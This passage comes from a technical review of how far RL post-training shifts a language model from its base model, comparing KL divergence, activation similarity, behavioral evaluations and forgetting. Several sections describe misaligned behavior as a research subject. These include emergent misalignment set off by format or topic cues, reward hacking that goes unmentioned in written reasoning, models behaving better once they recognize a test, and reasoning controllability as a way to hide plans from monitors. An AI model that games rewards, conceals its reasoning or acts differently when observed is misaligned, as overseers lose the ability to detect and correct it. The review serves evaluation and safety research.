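Other results in the paper make it doubtful that the change in activations caused the invented tools. In the SynTool-trained model, which had the 55-point rise, CKA fell by similar amounts on tool prompts and mathematics prompts, to about 0.86 to 0.88 in the first few layers. But those tool prompts came from SynTool, where suitable tools are available, so CKA may have been lower on the missing-tool prompts.

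The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the RL model's activations to tell correct responses from invented ones. The classifiers worked best from layer 20 onward, but their accuracy there was only a little over 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. They did worse in the early and middle layers, where CKA had fallen.

### Two studies of activations

Runwal and colleagues found much greater stability, with CKA between the mid-trained and RL models never below 0.9993. The choice of prompts probably explains part of the difference. Yin and colleagues found a gap between mathematics and tool prompts for the same pair of models, and Runwal and colleagues used three sets of text, none of which involved tools.

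But the results also differ on GSM8K problems, which both studies used, so the models or the training must matter too. On those problems, CKA fell to about 0.86 in the model trained on SynTool. Runwal and colleagues applied RL to subjects already covered in the models' mid-training and left unfamiliar subjects to future work. Training an ordinary assistant to reason and call tools in a new format may require larger internal changes.

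Part of the gap between mathematics and tool prompts could also arise because CKA compares how activations vary across texts. The same change lowers CKA more when the texts are alike, and requests for a missing tool may resemble one another more than mathematics problems do. Suppose the base model's activations vary along one direction, with a standard deviation of 3 on a varied set of prompts and 1 on a set of similar prompts. RL then adds unrelated variation, with a standard deviation of 1, along a perpendicular direction. CKA is 0.994 on the varied set and 0.707 on the similar one.

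Swapping the prompts would help separate these explanations. If CKA stayed near 1 when Runwal and colleagues' models processed the tool prompts, the models and their training would be the main cause. If CKA fell sharply, their finding of stable geometry would apply only to the kinds of text they tested.

### Training prompts, other prompts and templates

Results differ on whether distances are largest on prompts like those used in training, where the reward acts directly. Huan and colleagues' KL figures are largest on such prompts, but Yin and colleagues' CKA results show the opposite pattern. Measuring only on the training prompts can therefore overstate the change elsewhere or miss it.

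A model can keep changing after its KL on one kind of text levels off. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) measured a model's KL from its starting point during DPO, using the reference answers to an information-extraction task. It reports that this KL leveled off at about 0.08 nats per token while the model's preference for the responses that training favored kept growing. The paper warns that the drift may be larger on other tasks.

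In an RL run reported in *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (2026), the KL on responses stayed nearly flat, but the KL on users' queries rose throughout training. The query KL measures how much the probabilities the model gives to the queries have changed. The ordinary penalty didn't prevent this rise because it acts only on responses. Shifts in how a model predicts queries may not matter to users, since the model doesn't normally write them, but they show that the model was still changing while its response KL barely moved.

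With ordinary chat prompts, formatting can account for much of the distance. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared pairs of models by finding the tokens with the highest KL in their responses to real chat prompts. Most of the differences it found were superficial, such as one model marking options with headings where the other used bold text.

Even the wording around a question can change the apparent effect of RL. Wang and colleagues tested models on the same MATH-500 problems using two templates, each a standard text that surrounds the question. The table shows accuracy before and after RL.

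| Model | Template used in training | Other template |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-32B | 69.8% → 89.7% | 46.0% → 54.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.9% → 75.4% | 43.6% → 58.6% |

On the same problems, RL raised Olmo-3-32B's accuracy by about 20 points under the familiar template and about 8 under the unfamiliar one. When the researchers also started each response with a blank line under the unfamiliar template, the difference fell to about 1 point, with the base model scoring 91.5% and the RL model 92.4%. Accuracy isn't a distance between policies, but KL probably depends on the template in a similar way, because much of RL's effect on these models was to make certain openings more likely.

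A measurement meant to describe a deployed assistant should use the assistant's deployment template and system prompt. Using the training template would tend to overstate the effect of RL if the deployment template differs, and using no template would tend to understate it.

### The text that follows the prompt

The measured distance also depends on which model wrote the responses that both models score. Text from the base model rarely contains behavior that RL has introduced, so using it usually lowers the measured distance.

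Suppose the base model starts to cheat in one of every 1,000 responses and the RL model does so in half of its responses. Once a response has started to cheat, the two models' continuations differ by a further 5 nats. On responses from the RL model, the total reverse KL is 2.76 + 0.5 × 5, or about 5.3 nats. Adding up the same per-token divergences on responses from the base model gives 2.76 + 0.001 × 5, or about 2.8 nats. Using reference answers can cause a similar underestimate if they contain no cheating.

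When RL has suppressed a behavior, measuring the change requires text from the base model. For example, a base model might write long digressions that the RL model never begins, and only the base model's text would show how differently the two continue them. *Features as Rewards* (2026) therefore used both kinds of text, measuring forward KL on the base model's responses and reverse KL on the trained model's. This gives a proper estimate for each direction but leaves two numbers to report.

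Prompts that call for long responses raise the total KL and often lower the average KL per token. Davion and Rui (2026), in *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, trained 27 LoRA adapters on three datasets, with average response lengths from 5 to 622 tokens. Their method isn't RL, since it trains a model to match a frozen copy of itself that sees extra information, such as a worked solution, but the effect of response length applies to RL too.

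An adapter trained on logic problems had a KL divergence from its base of 4.10 nats per token, the highest in the study, but only 20.6 nats per response because its responses averaged 5 tokens. One trained on mathematics had 0.09 nats per token and 40.4 nats per response, with responses averaging 553 tokens. Across all 27 adapters, the rankings by the two measures were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.148. Whether a model's KL is higher on short factual questions or on long proofs could therefore depend on whether researchers average per token or per response.

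Moving from chat to multi-step agent tasks usually raises the total too. The average per token may still fall, because agents write a lot of routine text, such as file names copied from earlier output.

Chat prompts may also never produce the situations that follow from an agent's early choices. Yin and colleagues tested only single tool calls and note that the effects of invented tools might compound over longer tasks.

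### Behavior that needs a trigger

A model can also look almost unchanged on standard prompts but behave very differently when a particular cue appears. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Conditional misalignment*, using SFT on harmful examples. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task misbehaves broadly. Mixing in harmless examples had seemed to prevent this misbehavior.

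In one experiment, the harmful part of the training mixture was code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. The researchers then asked the models open-ended questions unrelated to coding, such as how to make money quickly. Even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. But when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the training examples, the rate was 25.0%. With the same system prompt and only 20% insecure code, it was 22.3%.

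These rates give a lower limit on the KL. If the original GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time under either system prompt, a rise to 0.4% requires a KL of at least about 0.003 nats, and a rise to 22.3% requires at least 1.0 nat. The distances could be larger, because the models may also have changed in ways unrelated to misalignment. If one prompt in 1,000 asked for a Python string, the rise to 22.3% would have to add only 0.001 nats to the average KL.

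The topic of a prompt can also trigger misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. None of the model's answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when it mentioned a fishing trip instead.

Further training on harmless conversations did not reliably remove the problem either. Models that had first learned to write insecure code passed the standard tests after training on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat, but they still misbehaved in response to coding cues.

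Because these experiments used SFT, they don't show how often RL creates triggers. In a related test, SFT on the model's own responses, which is closer to RL, reduced this kind of misalignment but did not eliminate it. A prompt set for measuring distance should include prompts that imitate the format and subject matter of the training tasks, including details that seem irrelevant. Even a very large set of ordinary questions would be a poor way to find such a trigger.

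### Averages, percentiles and worst cases

An average is the right summary for estimating the total amount of change across many requests. For a behavior that would be catastrophic even once, the highest values matter more. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from a prompt's elicitation probability p, which is the chance that a sampled response to it shows a given behavior. They define the worst-query risk as the largest p among n prompts, and the aggregate risk as the chance that the behavior appears at least once if the model answers each prompt once:

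$$\text{aggregate risk} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

Worst-query risk and aggregate risk cannot replace each other. If each of 100,000 prompts has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the worst-query risk is 0.001%, but the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one prompt succeeds, is 63%.

Jones and colleagues also found that the highest elicitation probabilities grow predictably as the number of prompts increases. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, then −log Q(n) follows a power law in n. In a made-up case, Q might be 10<sup>−8</sup> for one prompt in 100 and 10<sup>−4</sup> for one in 1,000. Here −log Q halves each time n grows tenfold, so the forecast is 10<sup>−2</sup> for one prompt in 10,000 and 10<sup>−1</sup> for one in 100,000.

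The researchers tested this on older models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models), using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000 prompts, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

Per-prompt KL would need a different formula because it has no upper limit, but extrapolating from the highest values could still work. Extrapolation works only if the rare cases continue a trend already visible in the sample. In the example with one changed prompt in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 would usually contain only zeros, leaving no trend to extend. The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as those in deployment, so it cannot account for triggers that the test distribution leaves out.

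Percentiles can also miss a change that affects only rare prompts. The 99th percentile is normally higher than the average, but in that example it is zero, below the average of 0.005 nats. Only the maximum would reveal the change, and the test would have to include the rare prompt.

The maximum KL across prompts rises with the number of prompts tested, so it means little unless researchers report that number. It also tends to come from a prompt whose KL was overestimated. Suppose the true KL is the same on all 10,000 prompts and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 nat. The highest estimate would typically be almost 4 nats too high. Researchers can correct for this by sampling new responses to the highest-scoring prompts and estimating the KL from only the new responses.

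## Differences in behavioral evaluations

A behavioral evaluation gives a model a set of prompts and counts how often its responses show a particular behavior, such as cheating on a task. A behavioral delta is the difference in that rate between two checkpoints. It bears on the small-update argument more directly than the other measures because it is based on what the models do. But a delta can also appear because one model follows the test's format better, because the scoring works differently on the two models' writing, or because one of them recognizes the test.

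### Subtracting two rates

Researchers give both checkpoints the same prompts, with the same system prompt, tools and sampling temperature. A judge, usually another language model with a written rubric, marks whether each response shows the behavior. With p as the share of marked responses and n as the number of responses from each model, the delta and its approximate 95% interval are

$$\Delta = p_{\text{RL}} - p_{\text{base}}, \qquad \Delta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_{\text{RL}}(1-p_{\text{RL}})}{n} + \frac{p_{\text{base}}(1-p_{\text{base}})}{n}}$$

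Suppose the base model cheats in 2 of 200 responses and the RL model in 8 of 200. The delta is 3 points, and the interval runs from about 0 to 6, so the cheating rate may have quadrupled or not changed at all. The formula is rough for counts this small. An exact test gives about a 10% chance of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the true rates are equal. With four times as many responses and the same rates, the interval would narrow to between 1.5 and 4.5 points.

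The calculation treats the 200 responses as independent, but they often aren't. If researchers sample 10 responses to each of 20 prompts, one prompt that elicits cheating could account for most of the cases. With a correlation of 0.3 between responses to the same prompt, the 200 responses carry about as much information as 54 independent ones, and the interval widens to between −3 and 9 points. Adding prompts would narrow the interval much more than adding samples per prompt. Even a narrow interval describes only these two checkpoints, and a second RL run from the same base might give a different rate.

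Judges make mistakes too. If a judge catches a share s of the real cases and wrongly flags a share f of the innocent responses, the measured rate is

$$p_{\text{measured}} = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Suppose a judge flags a fraction s of the responses that show a behavior and wrongly flags a fraction f of those that don't. If s and f are the same for both models, the judge's errors only shrink the measured difference between them. With s at 0.8 and f at 0.05, a true rise from 1% to 4% is measured as a rise from 5.75% to 8%. Errors that differ between the models are worse. If RL changes a model's style so that f rises from 0.05 to 0.08, the measured rate of a rare behavior rises by about 3 points even though the behavior hasn't changed.

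### When the base model can't take the test

A pretrained model continues text, so it may respond to a multiple-choice question by writing more questions. Suppose the base model gives readable answers to 80 of 200 prompts, and 8 of those answers are deceptive. The RL model gives readable answers to all 200, and 16 are deceptive. Deceptive answers have risen from 4% to 8% of all prompts but fallen from 10% to 8% of readable answers. The first comparison can mislead because it counts the new ability to answer as a change in disposition. The second can mislead because it compares the models on different prompts, and the 80 that the base model answered may be easier than the rest.

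The same problem affects behaviors that take skill. A model that can't find the grading script can't tamper with it, even if it is disposed to. Evaluators can check for this by explicitly telling both checkpoints to cheat. If the base model succeeds 90% of the time when told to cheat but cheats only 1% of the time otherwise, a later rise in unprompted cheating is mostly a change in disposition.

Starting from an instruction-tuned model avoids the format problem, but the measured difference leaves out the effects of training before that checkpoint. Giving the pretrained model some SFT first also has a drawback, because the SFT examples may change the dispositions researchers want to measure.

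### Ordinary drift

Any further training may shift a model's answers a little, so a statistically significant difference doesn't show that anything important changed. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) therefore requires a rise to be statistically significant and to exceed a minimum size based on how much harmless fine-tuning shifts the same model.

One study trained 17 models on 32 datasets and tested them for 16 failure modes, such as deception and sycophancy. Six of the datasets were harmless questions and answers on subjects like astronomy and music theory. Each failure mode had 200 multiple-choice questions with one misaligned option, and each model answered every question 20 times, giving 4,000 answers per model. With that many answers, a rise from 10% to 11.5% would pass a simple significance test if the answers were independent. Harmless training might cause a shift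 of that size, so a second requirement besides significance is useful. Testing many behaviors at once also makes false alarms more likely. With 16 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one is 56%.

All of this training was SFT. A fairer control for an RL model would be RL on a harmless task for the same number of steps. SFT often moves a model further than RL does, so a minimum taken from SFT could be too high and exclude small but real changes from RL.

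Chen and colleagues mainly aimed to predict from the training data which failure modes would increase. The choice of dataset explained more of the variation than either the model or the failure mode. A model's rate of misaligned answers before training only weakly predicted whether the rate would rise. This is some evidence against assuming that a model that gives few misaligned answers before training will be safe afterwards, at least for SFT on flawed data.

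Chen and colleagues also found that two evaluations of the same models can give different results. When they removed suspicious examples from UltraChat, a public set of conversations, the trained models usually gave fewer misaligned answers to the multiple-choice questions. But they found little benefit with Petri, an automated audit that uses open-ended conversations. Picking the honest option from a list is a different task from being honest in conversation, so a delta on one shouldn't be substituted for a delta on the other.

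### One rate, several profiles

A single misalignment rate can also hide which behaviors changed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduces EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight behaviors separately, using 3,202 test items. The paper tests 104 models, produced by training eight open-weight models with SFT on each of 13 narrow datasets meant to cause emergent misalignment. It compares each one with the instruction-tuned model it started from and excludes test items on the same subject as the training data.

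Domingues and colleagues express each change as a share of the room left for the behavior to increase:

$$\Delta_b = \frac{r_b(\text{trained}) - r_b(\text{start})}{1 - r_b(\text{start})}$$

where r<sub>b</sub> is the rate of behavior b. A rise from 60% to 77% gives a shift of 0.425, and so does a rise from 1% to about 43%. The two would mean very different things to someone deciding whether to deploy a model, so the starting rate needs to be reported too. In this benchmark, deception started at 46% to 70%, which makes its large shifts less dramatic than they look.

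The table gives results for five of the models, averaged over the training datasets. Capability is the average score on tests of science knowledge, mathematics and instruction following.

| Model | Average shift | Deception | Sycophancy | Capability | Coherent responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | −6.7 points | −23.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
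| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.116 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | +0.3 | −0.9 |

Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B have similar averages, but only Qwen3-8B became noticeably more sycophantic. Gemma-4-31B looks almost unaffected until one reads the deception column.

Most earlier studies of emergent misalignment used a single rate, often the share of misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions. Domingues and colleagues also gave those questions to all 104 trained models. The rate correlated well with the overall size of the change (rank correlation 0.84) but was a poor guide to which behaviors had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of trained models with identical rates, the largest difference on any one behavior was typically 0.28, four times what random variation in the test items would produce. Models trained on insecure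 code had an average rate of zero, but their discrimination score had shifted by 0.18.

For 12 of the 13 datasets, the researchers trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. The controls hardly shifted, so the prompts and fine-tuning itself can't explain the misalignment. The benchmark flags any model that loses more than five points of capability while becoming more misaligned, since a confused model can give a harmful answer by mistake. Ministral-3-14B had the largest average shift and also lost the most capability, so part of its score may come from that loss.

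The drop in coherence is harder to handle. The benchmark excludes incoherent responses from the behavior scores, so when a quarter of the responses are incoherent, the rest may not be typical. Refusals can cause a similar problem for sycophancy, because the benchmark counts only responses that engage with the prompt. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 requests and flatters the user in 10 of the other 50. After training, it refuses none and flatters the user in 20 of 100. The measured rate is 20% both times, although users see twice as much flattery after training. Domingues and colleagues therefore report the change in refusals separately.

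Qwen3.8-27B barely changed on any behavior, with an average shift of 0.001. It may be unusually resistant to this kind of training. But the LoRA adapters reached the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers, because the other layers use a different mechanism. Domingues and colleagues suggest that the training may have had less effect on the model for this reason.

### Comparisons across training stages

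The most direct behavioral support for the small-update argument comes from Google DeepMind, whose language model interpretability team described the work in an informal research update. The team took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, gave them only the SFT stage, and compared them with the production models, which had also been through RL and other training. The evaluations covered:

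- choices in alignment dilemmas, and signs that the model knew it was in a test
- unsafe answers to harmful requests, and refusals of harmless ones
- cheating on a programming task scored by a timing script that the model was not supposed to edit
- behavior on 50,000 anonymized prompts from real users

The SFT-only and production models scored similarly on all the evaluations. The team concludes that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT together, and says it had expected otherwise. It doesn't extend the claim to other model families or future versions of Gemini.

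This is good evidence that the later stages, including RL, left these particular rates roughly unchanged. The comparison begins after SFT, so it is not evidence that dispositions come from pretraining alone. If any of the SFT examples came from earlier models trained with RL, the SFT-only models would have learned some of RL's effects by imitation.

Two models with similar overall rates can also behave differently on individual tasks. For example, each could cheat on 10% of tasks but never on the same task. Counting how many tasks changed from honest to cheating, and how many changed from cheating to honest, would reveal these differences.

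The real-user results need extra caution because Google DeepMind warns that many of the judge's positives are probably false. Suppose the judge catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 2% of innocent responses. If a behavior tripled from 0.1% to 0.3% of responses, the share flagged would rise only from about 2.1% to 2.3%, a difference that would be hard to see on a chart.

Evaluating several checkpoints from a single RL run can show when a behavior appears, which comparing only the first and last models can't. OpenAI has used this method to track controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about what its written reasoning should look like, such as using a certain word. A model with high controllability might be able to hide a plan from a monitor that reads its reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that controllability falls quickly with more post-training. During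 RLVR, it fell by more than a factor of ten, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. By this measure, a long RL run made models less able to disguise their reasoning.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, is less reassuring. It examines which stages of training affect two rough indicators of how well a monitor can follow a model's reasoning: controllability, and the ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning down. RL and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. Some architectural changes and better pretraining, as measured by perplexity, improve unwritten reasoning. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text more accurately. A December post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the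 link with perplexity.

The two OpenAI results on RL point in opposite directions. The effect may depend on the model and the type of RL. Response length could also contribute, because the March study found lower controllability when models reasoned for longer, and RLVR often lengthens reasoning. "RL" is too broad a category to have one effect on this property. The November results also complicate the small-update argument, because improving pretraining could make a model harder to monitor even if the developer leaves RL unchanged.

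### When training changes the evidence

Evaluators often read a model's written reasoning to decide whether it cheated. If training makes the model less open about cheating, they miss more cases, and the measured rate of cheating can fall even as the actual rate rises.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which gives results from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Training put pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as on its answers. Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

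If the number of hacks grew by the same 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The hacks that the model discussed would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while those it did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. An evaluator who relied on the model's reasoning to detect hacks would have reported a 10% drop, and one who counted keywords would have reported a much larger drop.

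In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, which supports Google's explanation that the pressure made the model less open. OpenAI also accidentally graded written reasoning while training several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It saw no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

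Training can also make a model's reasoning more informative. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) rewarded a closer statistical connection between a model's reasoning and its output. This restored most or all of the lost monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become uninformative, and it helped monitors predict unsafe behavior in models without that problem. The results are encouraging for oversight, but they complicate measurement, because a model that reveals more in its reasoning may seem to misbehave more. Scoring actions separately from reasoning, as Google did, guards against mistaking a change in what the reasoning reveals for a change in behavior.

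### Models that recognize tests

A model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Suppose the base model recognizes 10% of test prompts and never cheats on those, but cheats on 5% of the rest. Its measured rate of cheating is 4.5%. After RL, it recognizes 70% of the prompts and still never cheats on those, but cheats on 10% of the rest. Its measured rate falls to 3%, even though it now cheats twice as often when it believes the task is real.

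OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Evaluators usually look for such signs in what the model writes, so they would miss a model that recognizes a test without mentioning it. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute report that many properties that monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

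Researchers can make a test harder for a model to distinguish from ordinary use by taking prompts from real users, as Google DeepMind did. But ordinary requests seldom give a model the chance to do something seriously harmful. Researchers can also run the same task with and without obvious signs of a test. A large difference in the rate of a behavior between the two versions would show that the behavior depends on those signs, although a small difference could mean that the model identified both versions as tests.

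In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR gave its best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR was not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk.

### The case for measuring behavior anyway

The best argument for using behavioral evaluations despite these criticisms is that they are the only method here that measures a disposition's effects directly. KL, weights and activations can be compared without a judge, but a shift along a "deception" direction inside the network is worrying only because someone has shown that the direction is associated with deceptive responses. If a model started to falsify test results while its activations looked normal, nobody would conclude that its disposition was unchanged.

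A small KL divergence from the base model limits how often the trained model can show a behavior, but that limit also depends on how often the base model shows it. The base model's rate has to come from a behavioral evaluation. If the base model recognized the tests and behaved better on them, the measured rate of an unwanted behavior would be too low, and so would the limit.

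## Which measures predict lost capabilities

Researchers can also use other measures to predict the results of behavioral evaluations. They have done this most thoroughly for forgetting, the loss of abilities a model had before training on a new task. They usually measure forgetting as the drop in average score on benchmarks unrelated to that task. As with rates of misbehavior, the average can hide changes on individual items. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) points out that newly correct answers can offset newly incorrect ones.

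### RL and SFT at equal performance

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. For each task, they trained dozens of models by GRPO and by SFT with different settings, to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. The RL runs used a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. In mathematics and chemistry, the responses used for SFT came from stronger models. They measured forgetting with six benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming.

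The RL models kept nearly all of their earlier scores as they improved at the new task. The SFT models' earlier scores fell further the more they improved, most sharply in mathematics, where even a small gain came with a substantial loss. The same pattern appeared in a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model that was trained to pick up a can and then tested on opening and closing drawers. SFT on the chemistry questions produced about the same trade-off between new and earlier skills in language models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

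### Nine measures on a small network

Finding out which measure predicts forgetting takes far more training runs than is practical with language models, so Shenfeld and colleagues studied the problem in a small network with about half a million weights. They first trained it on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing. The new task was to name any digit with the same parity as the one shown, so for a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct. Many policies could therefore get a perfect score, as with most language tasks. They then trained the network on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing.

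They collected about 500 results per training method, including checkpoints from partway through runs, and fitted a quadratic curve to predict forgetting from each measure. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect fit.

| Measure | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Output probabilities, Euclidean distance | 0.56 |
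| Weight change, Fisher-weighted | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |
| Activation change, Euclidean distance | 0.55 |
| Activation change, sum of absolute values | 0.52 |

All the output measures used inputs from the new task, so KL measured on pictures of digits predicted how much worse the model got at recognizing clothing. The Fisher-weighted measure predicted this much less well, even though its weights came from the old task, which looks like an advantage. Sparsity and rank have no R² because the sparsity disappeared in float32 and every method produced full-rank updates.

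This ranking comes entirely from the small network. For the language models, Shenfeld and colleagues report only the fit for KL, which had an R² of 0.71. They attribute the remaining variation to noise in estimating KL and accuracy, and note that the errors average zero. But errors from an ordinary least-squares fit with a constant term always average zero, so the zero average doesn't show that they are noise.

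They compared language models' representations separately, using a variant of CKA based only on each text's nearest neighbors. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, similarity to the base was 0.94 for an RL model and 0.56 for an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task. Representational similarity may therefore predict forgetting better than the activation measures in the table, but a comparison of two training methods can't establish that.

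### Testing KL with ideal labels

If a large KL causes forgetting, SFT should cause little forgetting when its training labels keep the KL small. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by making "oracle" labels for the digits. For each image, they took the base network's probabilities for the ten answers, set the wrong ones to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to one. SFT on labels sampled from these probabilities caused even less forgetting than RL.

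Training on two arbitrary sets of labels gave a similar result. One set used 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit, and the other chose between two digits for each parity. They led to different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but networks with the same KL had forgotten roughly the same amount. SFT on answers from an RL-trained network also matched RL's trade-off. The trade-off depended on the network's final policy, not the algorithm that produced it.

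The oracle test is good evidence that SFT doesn't have to cause more forgetting than RL. It is weaker evidence that KL in particular predicts forgetting, because labels so close to the network's own outputs probably also reduced the changes in weights and activations.

### Why RL stays close to its base

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the successful policy with the smallest reverse KL from the starting model. The proof begins with rejection sampling, which means drawing responses from a model and keeping only the correct ones. Let p be the model's distribution, S the set of correct responses and q any policy that always succeeds. Then

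$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \log p(S)$$

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the middle term is zero only when q is the distribution of the model's own correct responses. Rejection sampling therefore gives the closest policy that always succeeds. In the example below, answer A is wrong and answers B and C are right.

| Policy | A | B | C | Reverse KL from base |
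|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 |
| Rejection sampling | 0% | 75% | 25% | 0.916 nats |
| B and C equally often | 0% | 50% | 50% | 1.060 nats |
| Always B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.204 nats |
| Always C | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.303 nats |

The last four policies all score 100%. SFT could lead to any of them, depending on which answers its examples contain, and examples that always give C would move the model more than twice as far as necessary. The smallest possible distance depends only on how often the base model already succeeds. It is 0.916 nats if the base model succeeds 40% of the time and 6.9 nats if it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, so on a hard task even the closest successful policy can be far from the base model.

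A policy-gradient step then moves the model toward the filtered distribution. The theorem treats training as a repetition of these two operations, and it assumes that:

- there is a finite set of possible responses
- the model can represent a policy that always succeeds
- the available policies form an exponential family, a class of distributions with convenient geometry
- each step fits the filtered distribution exactly, or with errors that add up to a finite total over training

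Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally don't satisfy their theorem's assumption about exponential families. They also assume that every policy gives every response some probability. Such a policy can't succeed perfectly if any response is wrong, so the theorem makes sense only as a statement about a limit.

The theorem also depends on its assumption about fitting errors. If each answer in the example has its own adjustable score, a small policy-gradient step raises B's score three times as much as C's, because the model produces B three times as often. B's lead over C then grows beyond 3 to 1, and training moves the model away from the closest policy. This agrees with the evidence that RL often narrows a model's range of solutions. The theorem plausibly explains why RL tends to stay near the base model, but it doesn't guarantee that a real run ends at the nearest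 successful policy.

Experiments more directly support the role of on-policy data in limiting forgetting. On the chemistry questions, Shenfeld and colleagues compared GRPO with a simpler method that reinforces only the model's own correct responses. Models trained with either method forgot little. An offline method that also trained against incorrect responses behaved like SFT, so training against incorrect responses does not explain why the RL models forgot little.

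Chen, Razin and colleagues reached the same conclusion in *Retaining by Doing* (2026), using Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on general-knowledge questions, the model gained 11.1 points with SFT but lost 38.5 on other tasks, while with GRPO it gained 14.6 and lost nothing. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference in most cases. SFT also caused much less forgetting when the model generated fresh training responses at the start of each pass through the data. In a simplified simulation, however, RL also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far enough from anything the policy already did.

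### How well the relation holds elsewhere

Chen and colleagues also checked whether forward KL predicted forgetting. Across two small models, three training tasks and three methods, the correlation was 0.52, so a straight-line fit has an R² of only 0.27. For example, GRPO on an arithmetic puzzle moved Llama-3.2-1B by a KL of 70.6 without any loss on other tasks. SFT on general knowledge, using the model's own correct responses, moved Qwen2.5-1.5B by only 3.0, but the model lost 14 points on other tasks.

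Much of the irregularity comes from pooling different tasks. When the 18 results are separated by task, the correlation between KL and forgetting is about 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for each of the other two tasks. KL may therefore be useful for comparing models trained on the same task, even if its values can't be compared across tasks. But each task has only six results, and the gap between GRPO and SFT accounts for much of the correlation. Between the two kinds of SFT, the model with the larger KL forgot more in only two of six comparisons.

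*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) reports an even less regular relation in post-trained assistants that were taught new facts from documents. The comparison covers standard fine-tuning and its variants, not RL. The table shows the correlation between per-token KL on the training data and the drop in performance on two benchmarks. A positive value means that models with a larger KL tended to forget more.

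| Model | Training documents | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Synthetic news | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Synthetic news | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation is based on only six models, and none differs significantly from zero at the 5% level, which would require a value above about 0.81 or below −0.81. The negative values are a reason to doubt that the relation is universal, but we can't conclude from these data that it reverses on biomedical text.

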